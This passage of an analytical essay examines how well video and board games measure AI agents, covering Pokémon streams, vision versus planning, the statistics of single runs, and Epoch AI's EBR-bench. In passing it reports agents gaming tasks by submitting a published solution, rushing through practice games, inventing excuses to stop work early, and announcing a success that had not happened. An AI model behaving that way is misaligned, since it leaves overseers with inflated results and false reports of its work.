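Each human row is based on one postgraduate student, so the human figures are rough. Completion and progress differ because the models often got partway and then stalled. In a copy of Minecraft, for example, one agent collected 90% of the resources it needed before running out of actions.

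Ouyang and colleagues also grouped the games by the main ability each requires. The models did comparatively well at rule-based games such as Minesweeper and at games that require quick reactions. They did much worse at three games that need hardly any planning, such as Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to meet a ball. Weak planning is unlikely to explain failure at Breakout, but bad timing is as plausible a cause as poor vision. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to give the models the ball's position as text.

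The models also did badly at open-ended games such as the Minecraft clone, where memory and planning matter most. Poor vision may have contributed there too, but the results give no reason to think a model with perfect vision would have done well.

### Objects that go unnoticed

The tests so far assume that a model can either see a thing or not. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit that assumption in late 2025. According to viewers of the Pokémon stream, it recognized doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came on screen, which earlier Claude models could not do. Yet it kept missing the tree at the gym while it looked for an open path, and could spot the tree minutes later, once it had given up on finding a path.

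Opus 4.5 had similar trouble in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with arrow tiles that send the character spinning across the floor. The only way forward was over two arrows to the left, but Opus 4.5 believed its goal was to the right. It stood at that spot dozens of times and noticed the arrows fewer than five times. Near its goal, it also confused the arrows with green boxes, although it could mostly tell them apart elsewhere. After hours of looking for an elevator, it mistook a grey wall for one.

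People make comparable mistakes. In a well-known experiment, many viewers who were counting passes in a basketball game did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It is not known whether the cause is similar in a language model, but what the model detects in a game also depends on its current goal.

This makes the tests harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 falsely believed that the way forward was to the right, and neither of two ways of testing its vision would have revealed this. If a tester had shown it the screenshot on its own and asked what was in it, it would probably have named the arrows, and the tester would have concluded that its vision was fine. The model would probably have got through if the harness had listed the arrows as text, which would have led a tester to conclude that its vision was the problem.

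A better test would show a model the same screenshot several times, give it a different goal each time, and ask it to describe the scene. If it mentions a tree when its goal is to explore but not when its goal is to find a path, the goal is affecting what it notices. Better image processing alone might not fix the omission.

The evidence for this effect comes from viewers of one run by one model. Two months after the first reports, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* noted that later events had already made many of those reports' conclusions outdated. The observations still show that people can't always distinguish weak vision from weak planning, even when the whole run is public.

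### Questions about single pictures

Asking models about pictures outside any game tests their vision more directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some in plain text and some with an image. Each question targets one basic ability. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text.

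The 73% does not estimate the share of game failures due to vision. It depends partly on the mix of questions, since the same models would make more visual errors on a test with more pictures. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. No question required a long plan, so the models had little chance to make planning errors. The result does show that elementary mistakes were still concentrated in vision in November 2026.

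Even rare mistakes add up in a long game. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model that misread 2% of its screenshots would misread about 40 in 2,000 steps. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, because the next screenshot would correct them. But if the model wrongly writes in its notes that a wall closes off the north side of a cave, it may avoid the north for days. By then the bad note is causing the problem, and someone who joins the stream late would see only an unexplained refusal to go north.

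*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) divides visual mistakes more finely, attributing 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture implies, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. This cause is ambiguous in the same way as the tree, because a model can miss a cue that it would have described correctly if asked.

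Current models can be very good at one visual task and poor at another. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another, such as which is closer, correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), Astra said all three times that a person was looking at the viewer when the person's head faced forward but their eyes were turned left. *HumanSightBench* cautions that even its carefully chosen questions don't prove that perception caused a wrong answer.

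### Seeing as part of the job

Defenders of games as a test can accept all this and still argue that an employer doesn't care why an agent failed. If the work requires vision, a model that misreads what it sees can't do it, however good its plans are.

The reply is right for robots. Berman and colleagues let models steer a real four-legged robot around an office. Opus 4.6 saw a small trash can, wrongly concluded that it was out of the way, walked into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop of the hallways using vision alone. Better planning would not have prevented the collision with the trash can, and a test that supplied the can's exact position would have hidden the problem.

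The reply also holds for an agent that has to operate a program by looking at the screen and clicking, but not all computer use works that way. Browsers can describe a page's buttons and text fields in an accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind people rely on. The top system on Steel.dev's list of results for WebVoyager, a test of web browsing, uses this tree to read pages. Such an agent may do well at office work on the web and still be bad at spotting a tree on the screen in Pokémon.

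The reply is weakest for work in text or code. While Opus 4.5 was stuck looking for a gym in Pokémon, a programmer following the run reported that the same model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with a person reviewing the code and giving feedback. This is weak evidence about unsupervised work, but anyone who judged the model's programming by its Pokémon play would have badly underestimated it.

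The reason for a failure also matters for predicting what a model will do next. An engineer can sometimes fix poor vision in an afternoon by connecting the agent to the data behind the screen, but that would not have got Mythos Preview through the longer hallway course. Developers could publish two scores for each game, one from screenshots and one with the true state of the game as text. The text score would be mainly useful to a company that wants an agent to check its accounts, and the screenshot score to one that wants a robot in its warehouse.

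## What a single run can show

Developers who published both scores would still have to decide how many times the model should play each game. Most Pokémon projects have managed only one or two complete playthroughs per model.

A single finished run supports the claim that a model can finish a game. It is very weak evidence that the model usually finishes the game, which an employer needs to know, or that it plays better than a rival, which matters to a customer choosing between two models. When a company announces that its model has finished a game, readers may draw any of these three conclusions.

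### The arithmetic of a few runs

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of finishing the game each time it starts afresh. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of values of p that the results don't rule out. By convention, it excludes a low value of p if a model with that value would do at least this well less than 2.5% of the time. The chance of one success in one run is p, so that result gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. The chance of ten successes in ten runs is p^10, which equals 2.5% when p is about 69%, so the lower end of the interval rises to about 69%.

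| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% to 100% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |

A single failure is just as uninformative, since a model that nearly always finishes will sometimes fail on its first try.

With one run, the lower end of the interval depends heavily on the choice of formula. Under the Wilson interval, another standard method, the lower end for n successes in n runs is n/(n + 3.84). That is 72% for ten runs, close to the figure above, but 21% for one run instead of 2.5%.

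Comparing models is even harder. Suppose one model finishes 60% of its runs on average and another finishes 30%, and each plays once. The chance that only the better model finishes is 42%, so a single pair of runs identifies it less than half the time. There is a 12% chance that only the worse model finishes, and a 46% chance that both finish or both fail.

### Why thousands of steps are still one trial

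A playthrough contains thousands of decisions, but it provides less evidence than thousands of independent decisions would, because a mistake that gets into the model's notes or summaries can affect every later step.

Gemini 2.5 Pro confused Pokémon Blue with its later remakes and spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, though Blue has no such item. The harness replaced the recent history with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the summaries again every 1,000, so a false belief could persist long after the details that might have corrected it were gone. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it often took a very long time to undo.

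Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of dependence. If any two steps have a correlation of ρ, then n steps contain about as much information about the average step as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 steps contain about as much information as ten independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation in Pokémon, and it is presumably weaker between steps that are far apart, so the figure is only an illustration. The number of steps doesn't help at all in estimating whether the model would finish again, because there is still only one finished run.

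*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) looked for the same dependence in ordinary work. Ten openly available models attempted 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. With a standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. For some models, it fell faster than it would have if errors were independent, and the researchers concluded that "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

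That may well be true, but the fall in success is poor evidence for it, because the steps in longer tasks may be harder. Clustered errors would also leave more runs free of errors, so success should fall more slowly. The Gemini run is better evidence, because observers could follow one false belief through hours of play.

Dependence also means that one chance event can change the whole result. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that set out to kill the dragon at the end of the game. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve of the items that open the portal to the dragon's lair. Dropped items vanish after a few minutes, and a teammate picked these up with two and a half minutes to spare. The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, but a slightly slower rescue could have added hours, since bringing back one of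 the ingredients for these items had taken more than six hours.

### Undisclosed attempts

The interval for one success in one run assumes there was only one run. If a developer tried k times and announced a success, the relevant probability is that of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finishes one run in a hundred has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

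When people say that someone can do something, they normally mean that the person could do it again if asked. A model that finished the game once in 100 attempts "can" finish it only in a strict sense, so an announcement that omits the number of attempts doesn't support the normal meaning. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a test of programming agents, warns that some teams in its field report the best of several attempts as if it were the only one.

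Faldor's team disclosed that the Minecraft win was "a single run, the first launch we tried". Anthropic did not report the number of attempts behind Fable 5's win at FireRed. Even a first-try success can be misleading, because a team whose first launch failed might have tried again or published nothing. A live stream guards against this better because viewers know about the attempt before anyone knows the outcome.

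### How much repeated runs differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue the first time and 406.5 hours the second, but both the harness and the model had changed between runs. The second run's prompt also told Gemini to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, partly to prevent mistakes like the search for tea. The second run was faster even though Gemini went through a dungeon, probably the hardest in the game, that it had skipped the first time.

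The difference between the runs is especially clear in the Safari Zone, where the player has to collect two items within 500 steps or pay to start again. Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. Better tools or a better model may explain the improvement, but it may also be luck. When Karten and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the opening of Pokémon Emerald several times with one harness, the slowest run took more than three times as long as the fastest. A twofold difference between two runs is therefore not surprising, even with the same model and harness.

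*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more repetitions. Its published records cover 298 complete games of Slay the Spire 2, but they span several models and difficulty settings and can't be pooled into one success rate. The main comparison uses 50 games, ten for each of five versions of an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, all playing the same character at the easiest setting. To avoid picking favourable games, the researchers counted the first ten that each version completed.

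| Version of the agent | Wins in ten games | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy guides or memory, restricted prompt | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Full prompt only | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Each of three versions with written strategy guides | 6 | 31% to 83% |

The guides seem to have doubled the win rate, from three in ten to six in ten, but a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the guides made no difference. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the result as suggestive. They would have needed about 40 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. They note that studies of language models in games typically use 3 to 25.

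Agents doing office and programming tasks vary in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of a set of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. A demonstration that showed one successful attempt at each task could therefore include more than twice as many tasks as the agent solved every time.

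Some of this unreliability came from vague instructions. When the instructions specified what counted as success, the agent solved 58% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 45%. A failed run may therefore reflect the tester's wording as well as the model.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation in results but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst total scores differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. A playthrough's result isn't averaged over 500 tasks, so we should expect it to vary much more.

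Another run of the same task can reverse the ranking of two models. In an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model outscored a Gemini model 0.80 to 0.10 on the first run, but the Gemini model led 0.70 to 0.10 on the third.

What counts as reliable also depends on the user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between getting the same outcome each time, taking a similar path to it, and using similar amounts of time and money. Gemini's two runs had the same outcome, but one took twice as long, which would have doubled the cost for a company paying by the hour.

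Most of these studies used models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may vary less between runs. In SpireClimb's repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of the time at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, which is good evidence that it usually wins at that setting. There is no comparable evidence that a model that has completed a full Pokémon playthrough would usually do so again.

### The cost of repetition

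Full playthroughs are rare mainly because they are slow and expensive. Ten runs as long as Gemini's second run would take 169 days back to back, and the model would probably be out of date before they ended. Zhang's second run began less than three weeks after the first finished, and by then a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available.

Running several copies of the game at once saves time but not money. The Minecraft win cost about $520 at the model's introductory price. It would take 36 straight wins to put the lower end of the interval above 90%, and at that price 36 runs would cost about $19,000. Cost is a good excuse for not doing more runs for most hobbyists, including Hu, whose credit ran out in the middle of a run. Google or Anthropic could easily afford them, so the excuse is weak when a company like that uses a finished game to advertise a model.

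Testers can also repeat a shorter part of the game. Karten and colleagues stopped at the first gym to keep costs reasonable, although even that took thousands of steps. Testers could also save the game before a difficult section, such as the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, and start 20 attempts from that point. This would measure the success rate for that section fairly cheaply, but it would miss the effects of earlier mistakes unless the tester saved the agent's notes from several runs and started attempts with each set.

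### What watching a run adds

Defenders of single runs argue that close observation reveals details that an average hides. A developer can't tell from a 30% success rate whether the model misread the screen, forgot its goal or was unlucky. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that successes can be just as hard to interpret. In one case, an agent earned full marks on a task about discovering an efficient sorting method by handing in a published solution.

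The detailed record of the Minecraft run includes events that a table listing only the win would omit. The team had been able to reach the dragon for nearly eight hours before an agent pointed out that crystals on top of pillars kept restoring its health. The model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so the agents had probably failed to use information they already had. One agent also announced a success that hadn't happened, then corrected itself two minutes later.

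A single run can sometimes show that a model solved a problem without recalling a published solution. On a sloping road in Pokémon Blue, Gemini got stuck on a tile that a player can leave only by pressing buttons faster than Zhang's harness allowed. After four hours of failed attempts, it used the move Fly to travel to another town. No walkthrough could have described this trap, because the harness created it. Gemini must have worked out the escape for itself, even if it took a long time and already knew what Fly does.

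A single observation like this can show that a behaviour is possible and suggest how it came about. It can't show how common the behaviour is or whether another model would have done better in the same place. We can't tell from the Minecraft record, for example, whether a second team would overlook the crystals for eight hours or eight minutes. Viewers may badly misjudge how common a behaviour is because they remember spectacular failures better than hours of competent walking.

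It is also difficult to establish causes from a single run. *Gemini 2.5* describes a state resembling panic, in which the model kept repeating that its team needed healing and failed to use its route-finder. Viewers noticed this often enough that it was probably not a coincidence. But a team tends to be weak in the middle of a difficult dungeon, where the model might have played badly anyway. A tester could check by loading one saved position 20 times, ten with a healthy team and ten with a weak one, and counting how often the model uses the route-finder in each case.

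## Earthborne Rangers: a game chosen to avoid these faults

In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, designed to test whether a model gets better at an unfamiliar task with practice, as a new employee would. The model plays the same board game, Earthborne Rangers, ten times in a row. The player uses a deck built beforehand to explore a wilderness, get past obstacles and complete missions. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. It also works almost entirely through cards, so a program can present it as text and poor vision can't explain a poor score.

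### Eight practice games and two that count

One game covers the first five in-game days of a 20- to 25-day campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include missions, rewards and certain notable events. The model doesn't get a list of these objectives and has to discover what counts.

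The model plays eight practice games and then two scored ones, and its result is the better of the two scores. It is told this at the start, so it can try a strange idea in a practice game without lowering its result. Epoch repeats the ten-game run five times for each model.

The harness supplies the rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map, and a route-finder for models that have trouble reading the map, but no walkthrough. By default, the context is compacted whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a single game. The model can keep exact information from the first game to the tenth only by writing it in its notes. The model itself does not change between games, so "learning" here means writing down useful lessons and acting on them later.

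### Flat scores in July 2026

The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play up to 30 games in a row, and their scores stayed roughly flat. All three remained far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

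Much of the trouble came from a rule called fatigue. When a creature or obstacle harms the player, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards. A good player deals with threats first, using few resources, but the models often went straight for the objective and took the damage.

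| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Experienced human | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit the formula 24/(1 + f), where f is the fatigue per round, as expected if the player starts each day with 24 cards and uses one per round in ordinary play. The models were about halfway between random play and the expert in fatigue, but only a quarter of the way in rounds. A player with half the expert's rounds has much less time to complete objectives.

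The models also tried few decks. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The broadest choices alone (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck, but each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and some used one type in all of them. Keeping one deck can be reasonable, since eight practice games cover at most a quarter of the types and a fixed deck makes it easier to tell whether a new tactic works, but the models' tactics didn't improve either. Variety alone wasn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8 and still scored lower.

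In the 30-game version, where only the last six games counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended practice games 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the scored ones.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. They achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch considered modest for what was essentially an answer key. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps to follow, and the gain was larger. The small gain in July was therefore partly due to the first guide, because general advice about fatigue still leaves the player to work out what to do in each round.

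Epoch AI concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning they do well mainly at tasks that resemble their training data. It ran each model only one to three times, so the exact scores were unreliable, but a large improvement over 30 games would probably have been visible even in a single run.

### Learning scores

A flat series of scores can be misleading, because a player who experiments in practice may do badly and still learn a lot. In late July, Epoch introduced a better measure. Alongside the normal runs, it gave models runs of only two games and told them to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two kinds of run:

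learning score = (best of the last two games after practice) − (best of two games without practice)

If a model averages 12 objectives with practice and 9 without, its learning score is 3. This slightly understates the value of experience, because even the short run lets the model play one game before its second.

The first learning scores, from July, were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which indicated that models don't improve with practice. By October, that finding was out of date. Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and that other frontier models had gained between two and three.

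The strength of this evidence depends on how much a model's results vary from run to run. If the standard deviation were three objectives, then with five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 objectives. A learning score of two could then easily be due to chance, but a score of five would be unlikely to be. Opus 5.5's score of five probably overstates its improvement somewhat, because it is the highest among several models and settings. The similar improvements across several models are better evidence than any single score.

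Learning scores also have a ceiling. A model that achieves 19 objectives without practice can gain at most two more. A low learning score may therefore mean that the model learns badly or that it had little room to improve, and readers need the score without practice to distinguish the two.

### The human players

Epoch originally compared the models with one experienced player's recollections. From 15 July to 15 August 2026, it ran an experiment with 15 people recruited through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A score of at least 10 earned a 25% bonus, labelled "better than AI", and a score of at least 15 earned another 25%. The participants played through a text interface built on the same game engine that the models used.

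Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out early. The best of the others achieved all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have on average scored above the median human and have occasionally matched the best human.

Thirteen people are too few to locate the median precisely. Even if they had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the wider population's median would run from their third-lowest score to their third-highest. They were instead friends and colleagues of people who build game benchmarks, so they probably like complicated games more than most people do, and some already knew this one. If the two who left would have scored lowest, leaving them out also raised the median a little.

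Other conditions may have lowered the human scores. Participants could stop early by declaring in advance that their next two games would count, so some may have practised less than the models did. Participants got no bonus for going beyond 15. Epoch asked them not to look for help online and relied mostly on their cooperation, but it believes the internet has little useful advice for this version of the game.

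People's learning scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch subtracted each participant's best result in the first two games from their best result in the two scored games. Participants knew that the first two didn't count, which may have lowered their results in those games and exaggerated the improvement. Epoch read records of their play and found nobody who treated the early games as unimportant, so the exaggeration is probably small.

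The median human here comes from a small, well-paid and probably motivated group. Beating that median is still a demanding standard, and a higher one than most of the Pokémon runs offered.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Astra's jump in score depended heavily on one card. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the benchmark's researchers, reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card. It let Astra bypass much of what Epoch wanted to test, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently.

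In Epoch's newsletter, Stewart called this "a creative way to break" the benchmark, but Astra broke no rule of the game. Epoch accepts that the strategy was legitimate, and the best human player had used it too. Earlier models had also played the card but hadn't identified how powerful it was. On 22 September, Epoch removed the card from the game and from all the reference material because it didn't want the test to depend on whether a model could find "one weird trick".

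There are good reasons for the ban. A test with 21 objectives should distinguish many levels of skill, but if one discovery is worth most of the points, the score mainly depends on whether a model made that discovery. If people write about the trick online, later models may also learn it in training, even though Epoch chose the game for its obscurity.

The case against the ban starts with Epoch's criticism in July that models explored too few strategies. Epoch said that an intelligent player would use the practice games to try many decks. Astra then found the best strategy anyone had found, and Epoch banned it. Astra was told to achieve as many objectives as possible and was not required to manage fatigue. An employer who asked for a faster way to process invoices would be glad if an agent found one that made half the old procedure unnecessary.

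The ban also makes the comparison with people less fair. The human players finished in August, while the card was still allowed, and the top player's perfect score relied on it. Astra's published score comes from games without it. The best human score on Epoch's charts was therefore achieved with a powerful card that newer models can't use. Epoch found that removing the card made no significant difference to several other leading models, so comparisons between models are mostly still fair. But the best human was the only player besides Astra known to have exploited the card well.

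A perfect score with the card doesn't by itself prove that Astra learned from practice. It may have discovered the strategy through trial and error over eight games, or it may have worked it out from the card's text and the rules before the first game. Either would be impressive, but Epoch built the test to measure only the first. Runs with the card allowed but no practice games would help distinguish the two. If Astra still scored 21, it almost certainly didn't need the practice.

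On balance, the ban changed the test from measuring how well a model can learn to score by any legal means to measuring how well it can learn the skills the designers had in mind. Both are reasonable things to measure, and Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as well, although only the scores without it appear on the leaderboard. The greater danger is that Epoch will ban the next unexpected strategy too, so that models can succeed only in ways the designers foresaw. A rule written in advance would help, such as banning any card that raises an expert's score by more than a stated amount.

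### The outside audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of the test in July 2026. The auditors called the game itself "extremely well constructed" but said that, as a test of learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", or failing to bring out what the models can do. They found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them.

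| What the auditors suggested | What Epoch did |
|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see whether they produce any learning | Compared runs with and without practice games instead |
| Make agents reorganize their notes regularly | Declined |
| Allow far more games | Tried runs of 18 games, then dropped them as expensive and little use |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit breaks in the game | Declined |
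| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, though it found the idea compelling |

Epoch's reason for leaving the model's notes alone is convincing. Knowing when to tidy one's notes is part of learning on the job, and if the harness forced the model to tidy them, any improvement would be partly due to the harness.

Its position on compaction is weaker, because the settings can change a score as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of each model's maximum context. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better at the lower setting, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Those gaps equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about the same as most of the learning scores reported in October. Epoch now gives the Fable models the higher setting and all other models the lower one. It also lets each model use its own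 developer's compaction method, because customers would do the same. That is sensible for someone choosing a product, but a difference between two models' scores may come from how their contexts were summarized.

Epoch also looked for missing abilities in other ways. Before launch, it informally tried letting models run code and putting them in Claude Code and Codex, but saw no significant gains. In September it added a second harness, in which the main agent can send up to four helpers to play separate games at once, partly because single agents kept trying the same strategies. It conceded to the auditors that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

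The auditors also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed on 27 August. The human players had finished by then, so they presumably played with the bug, while Astra played without it. The audit gave no overall verdict because the format didn't yet include one. Later reviews were often stricter or less conclusive. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that one benchmark had been graded "Verified" and three "Flawed", while there wasn't enough information to judge another four.

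### Objections that remain

The scores don't form a clean trend. Epoch used four versions of the test in under twelve weeks, changing the scoring, the prompt, the compaction settings and the game. The first version averaged the scored games, while later versions take the better of two. If a model's scores vary independently between games with a standard deviation of three objectives, taking the better of two raises its average score by about 1.7 objectives without any improvement in play. Comparisons between July and the autumn should therefore rely on models that Epoch retested under the new rules.

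The game may also not stay obscure. In July, Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly improve performance at this game and similar ones, and that AI companies had probably not tried it. They would have a reason to if the benchmark became well known. Astra's improvement could come from better general reasoning, training on similar board games, or both, and results on one game aren't enough to tell which.

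The eight practice games don't count towards the score, and a bad result in one of the two scored games does no harm if the other goes well. Within a game, however, wasted cards shorten the day, so a model can't keep making mistakes until it succeeds, as it can in Pokémon. A strong result is good evidence that a model can use a limited supply of turns well after a chance to practise, but much weaker evidence that it can do a job where the first attempt has to be right.

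EBR-bench also covers only one way of learning from experience, which is carrying a lesson through several rounds of compaction into a new game of Earthborne Rangers. ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a model learns small puzzles. ARC Prize counts actions because they show "how much experience with an environment was required", and Astra needed fewer than the human baseline. A model can understand a small puzzle quickly and still fail to carry what it learned into a new game.

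Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) describes a test that goes beyond games, covering six areas that include software engineering, database querying and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each series of tasks contains a hidden pattern that a system can discover only if it remembers earlier tasks. If the models that gained most from practice at Earthborne Rangers also gained most on these tasks, Epoch's learning scores would be much better evidence of a general ability to learn.

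## The reply that games test persistence and error recovery

Epoch AI defended its use of a board game to study learning by arguing that "the core activity of figuring something out from scratch is similar" whether someone is starting a job or trying to understand something new in science. Others defend games as tests of long tasks. David Hershey treated Pokémon as a "long-term solo project" for Claude, according to The Information. The Hugging Face article on TextQuests, the set of text adventures described earlier, argues that tests based on real work cover only a few specific skills, such as coding, while an open game world requires an agent to direct itself for a long time as its record of past events grows. Zhang and colleagues chose commercial games for VideoGameBench partly because designers make them easy for people to pick up, so a model that fails at one probably isn't failing for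 lack of professional expertise.

The strongest version of the argument has three premises:

- Long work often fails because an agent loses track of what it was doing, carries a false belief forward, or repeats an action that has already failed.
- Long games provoke the same failures.
- An agent overcomes them in the same way in both settings, by keeping good notes, checking its beliefs against what it observes, and changing its plan.

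If all three are true, an agent that gets through hundreds of hours of a game has shown an ability that an employer needs.

The Pokémon streams showed that long games provoke these failures. In March 2025, Claude spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City. It got through the house that leads out, then jumped down a ledge back into the city to talk to a character it had almost certainly met before, according to GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* concluded at the time that Claude reasoned well over short stretches, such as battles, but had a poor memory and was bad at managing its own activity. Agents used for work had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described making steady progress across many sessions, each with limited context, as an open problem.

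The third premise is harder to establish, because "persistence and error recovery" covers several different abilities.

### Persistence, error detection and error recovery

Persistence means continuing to work towards a goal when progress stops. Error detection means noticing that a belief or plan conflicts with the evidence. Error recovery means replacing the faulty belief or plan, repairing any damage it caused, and acting on the replacement from then on. An agent can persist for weeks without detecting its error, or detect an error and repeat it an hour later.

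Claude Opus 4.5 showed how far persistence alone can get a player in Pokémon. In the Pokémon Mansion, a maze of switches and barriers, it couldn't work out which switch affected which barrier and kept writing its mistakes into its notes. It spent about 112,000 steps there, almost half of the 230,000 it had taken by the time it got stuck in Victory Road. Viewers thought it eventually found the key by luck.

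Even that persistence came partly from the harness, which prompts the model for another action after every step, so the model can't give up. One version of Claude wrote a formal letter asking someone to reset the game.

Developers also use loops to keep work agents going. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a loop that started a new session whenever one ended, and remarks that Claude "has no choice" about continuing. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, reports that agents sometimes find an excuse to stop early, such as that it's getting late and the work can wait until tomorrow. He uses a loop that asks the agent whether it has really finished and sends it back to work, up to 20 times. In a talk written up by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic pointed out that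 viewers of an impressive demonstration usually don't see what keeps the agent going.

Long tasks require persistence, but a few lines of code that keep prompting the model can supply much of it. A finished game is therefore weak evidence that the model would have continued unprompted. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up long tasks too early when it detected that its context was nearly full, and that Opus 4.5 did not. A Pokémon stream would probably not have revealed this difference, because its code prompts the model for another button press even if the model would otherwise stop.

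The argument therefore depends mainly on error detection and recovery. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered well in Pokémon Blue after its starting fire Pokémon left it at a disadvantage and it lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses water types. It spent over 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against water, and won the rematch. But a lost battle is an unmistakable sign of a problem, whereas a player in a maze can't tell from any single step that the whole approach has failed.

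Opus 4.7 seemed better than Opus 4.5 at noticing when it was stuck, but it also raised false alarms. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to fetch a move that lights up the cave. It didn't need the move, because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. A viewer who knew the earlier runs thought it should have kept trying. To recover from errors, an agent has to tell a wrong plan from a slow one, or it may walk in circles for weeks or abandon plans that would have worked. Its step count doesn't show whether it can do this.

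### A false note and its correction

Gemini's search for tea showed how long a false belief can survive in an agent's summaries. Lance Martin of Anthropic describes an even clearer case in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026). Claude had written a wrong location in its Pokémon notes, which led it to misjudge where it was, fall through a trapdoor and lose progress. It fell through the same trapdoor in all five repeats that used the uncorrected notes. With no notes, it hardly progressed.

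Martin then had a separate process review the notes between sessions and compare them with records of earlier play. Anthropic calls this "dreaming". The review corrected the location, and Claude avoided the trapdoor and went on to the next area.

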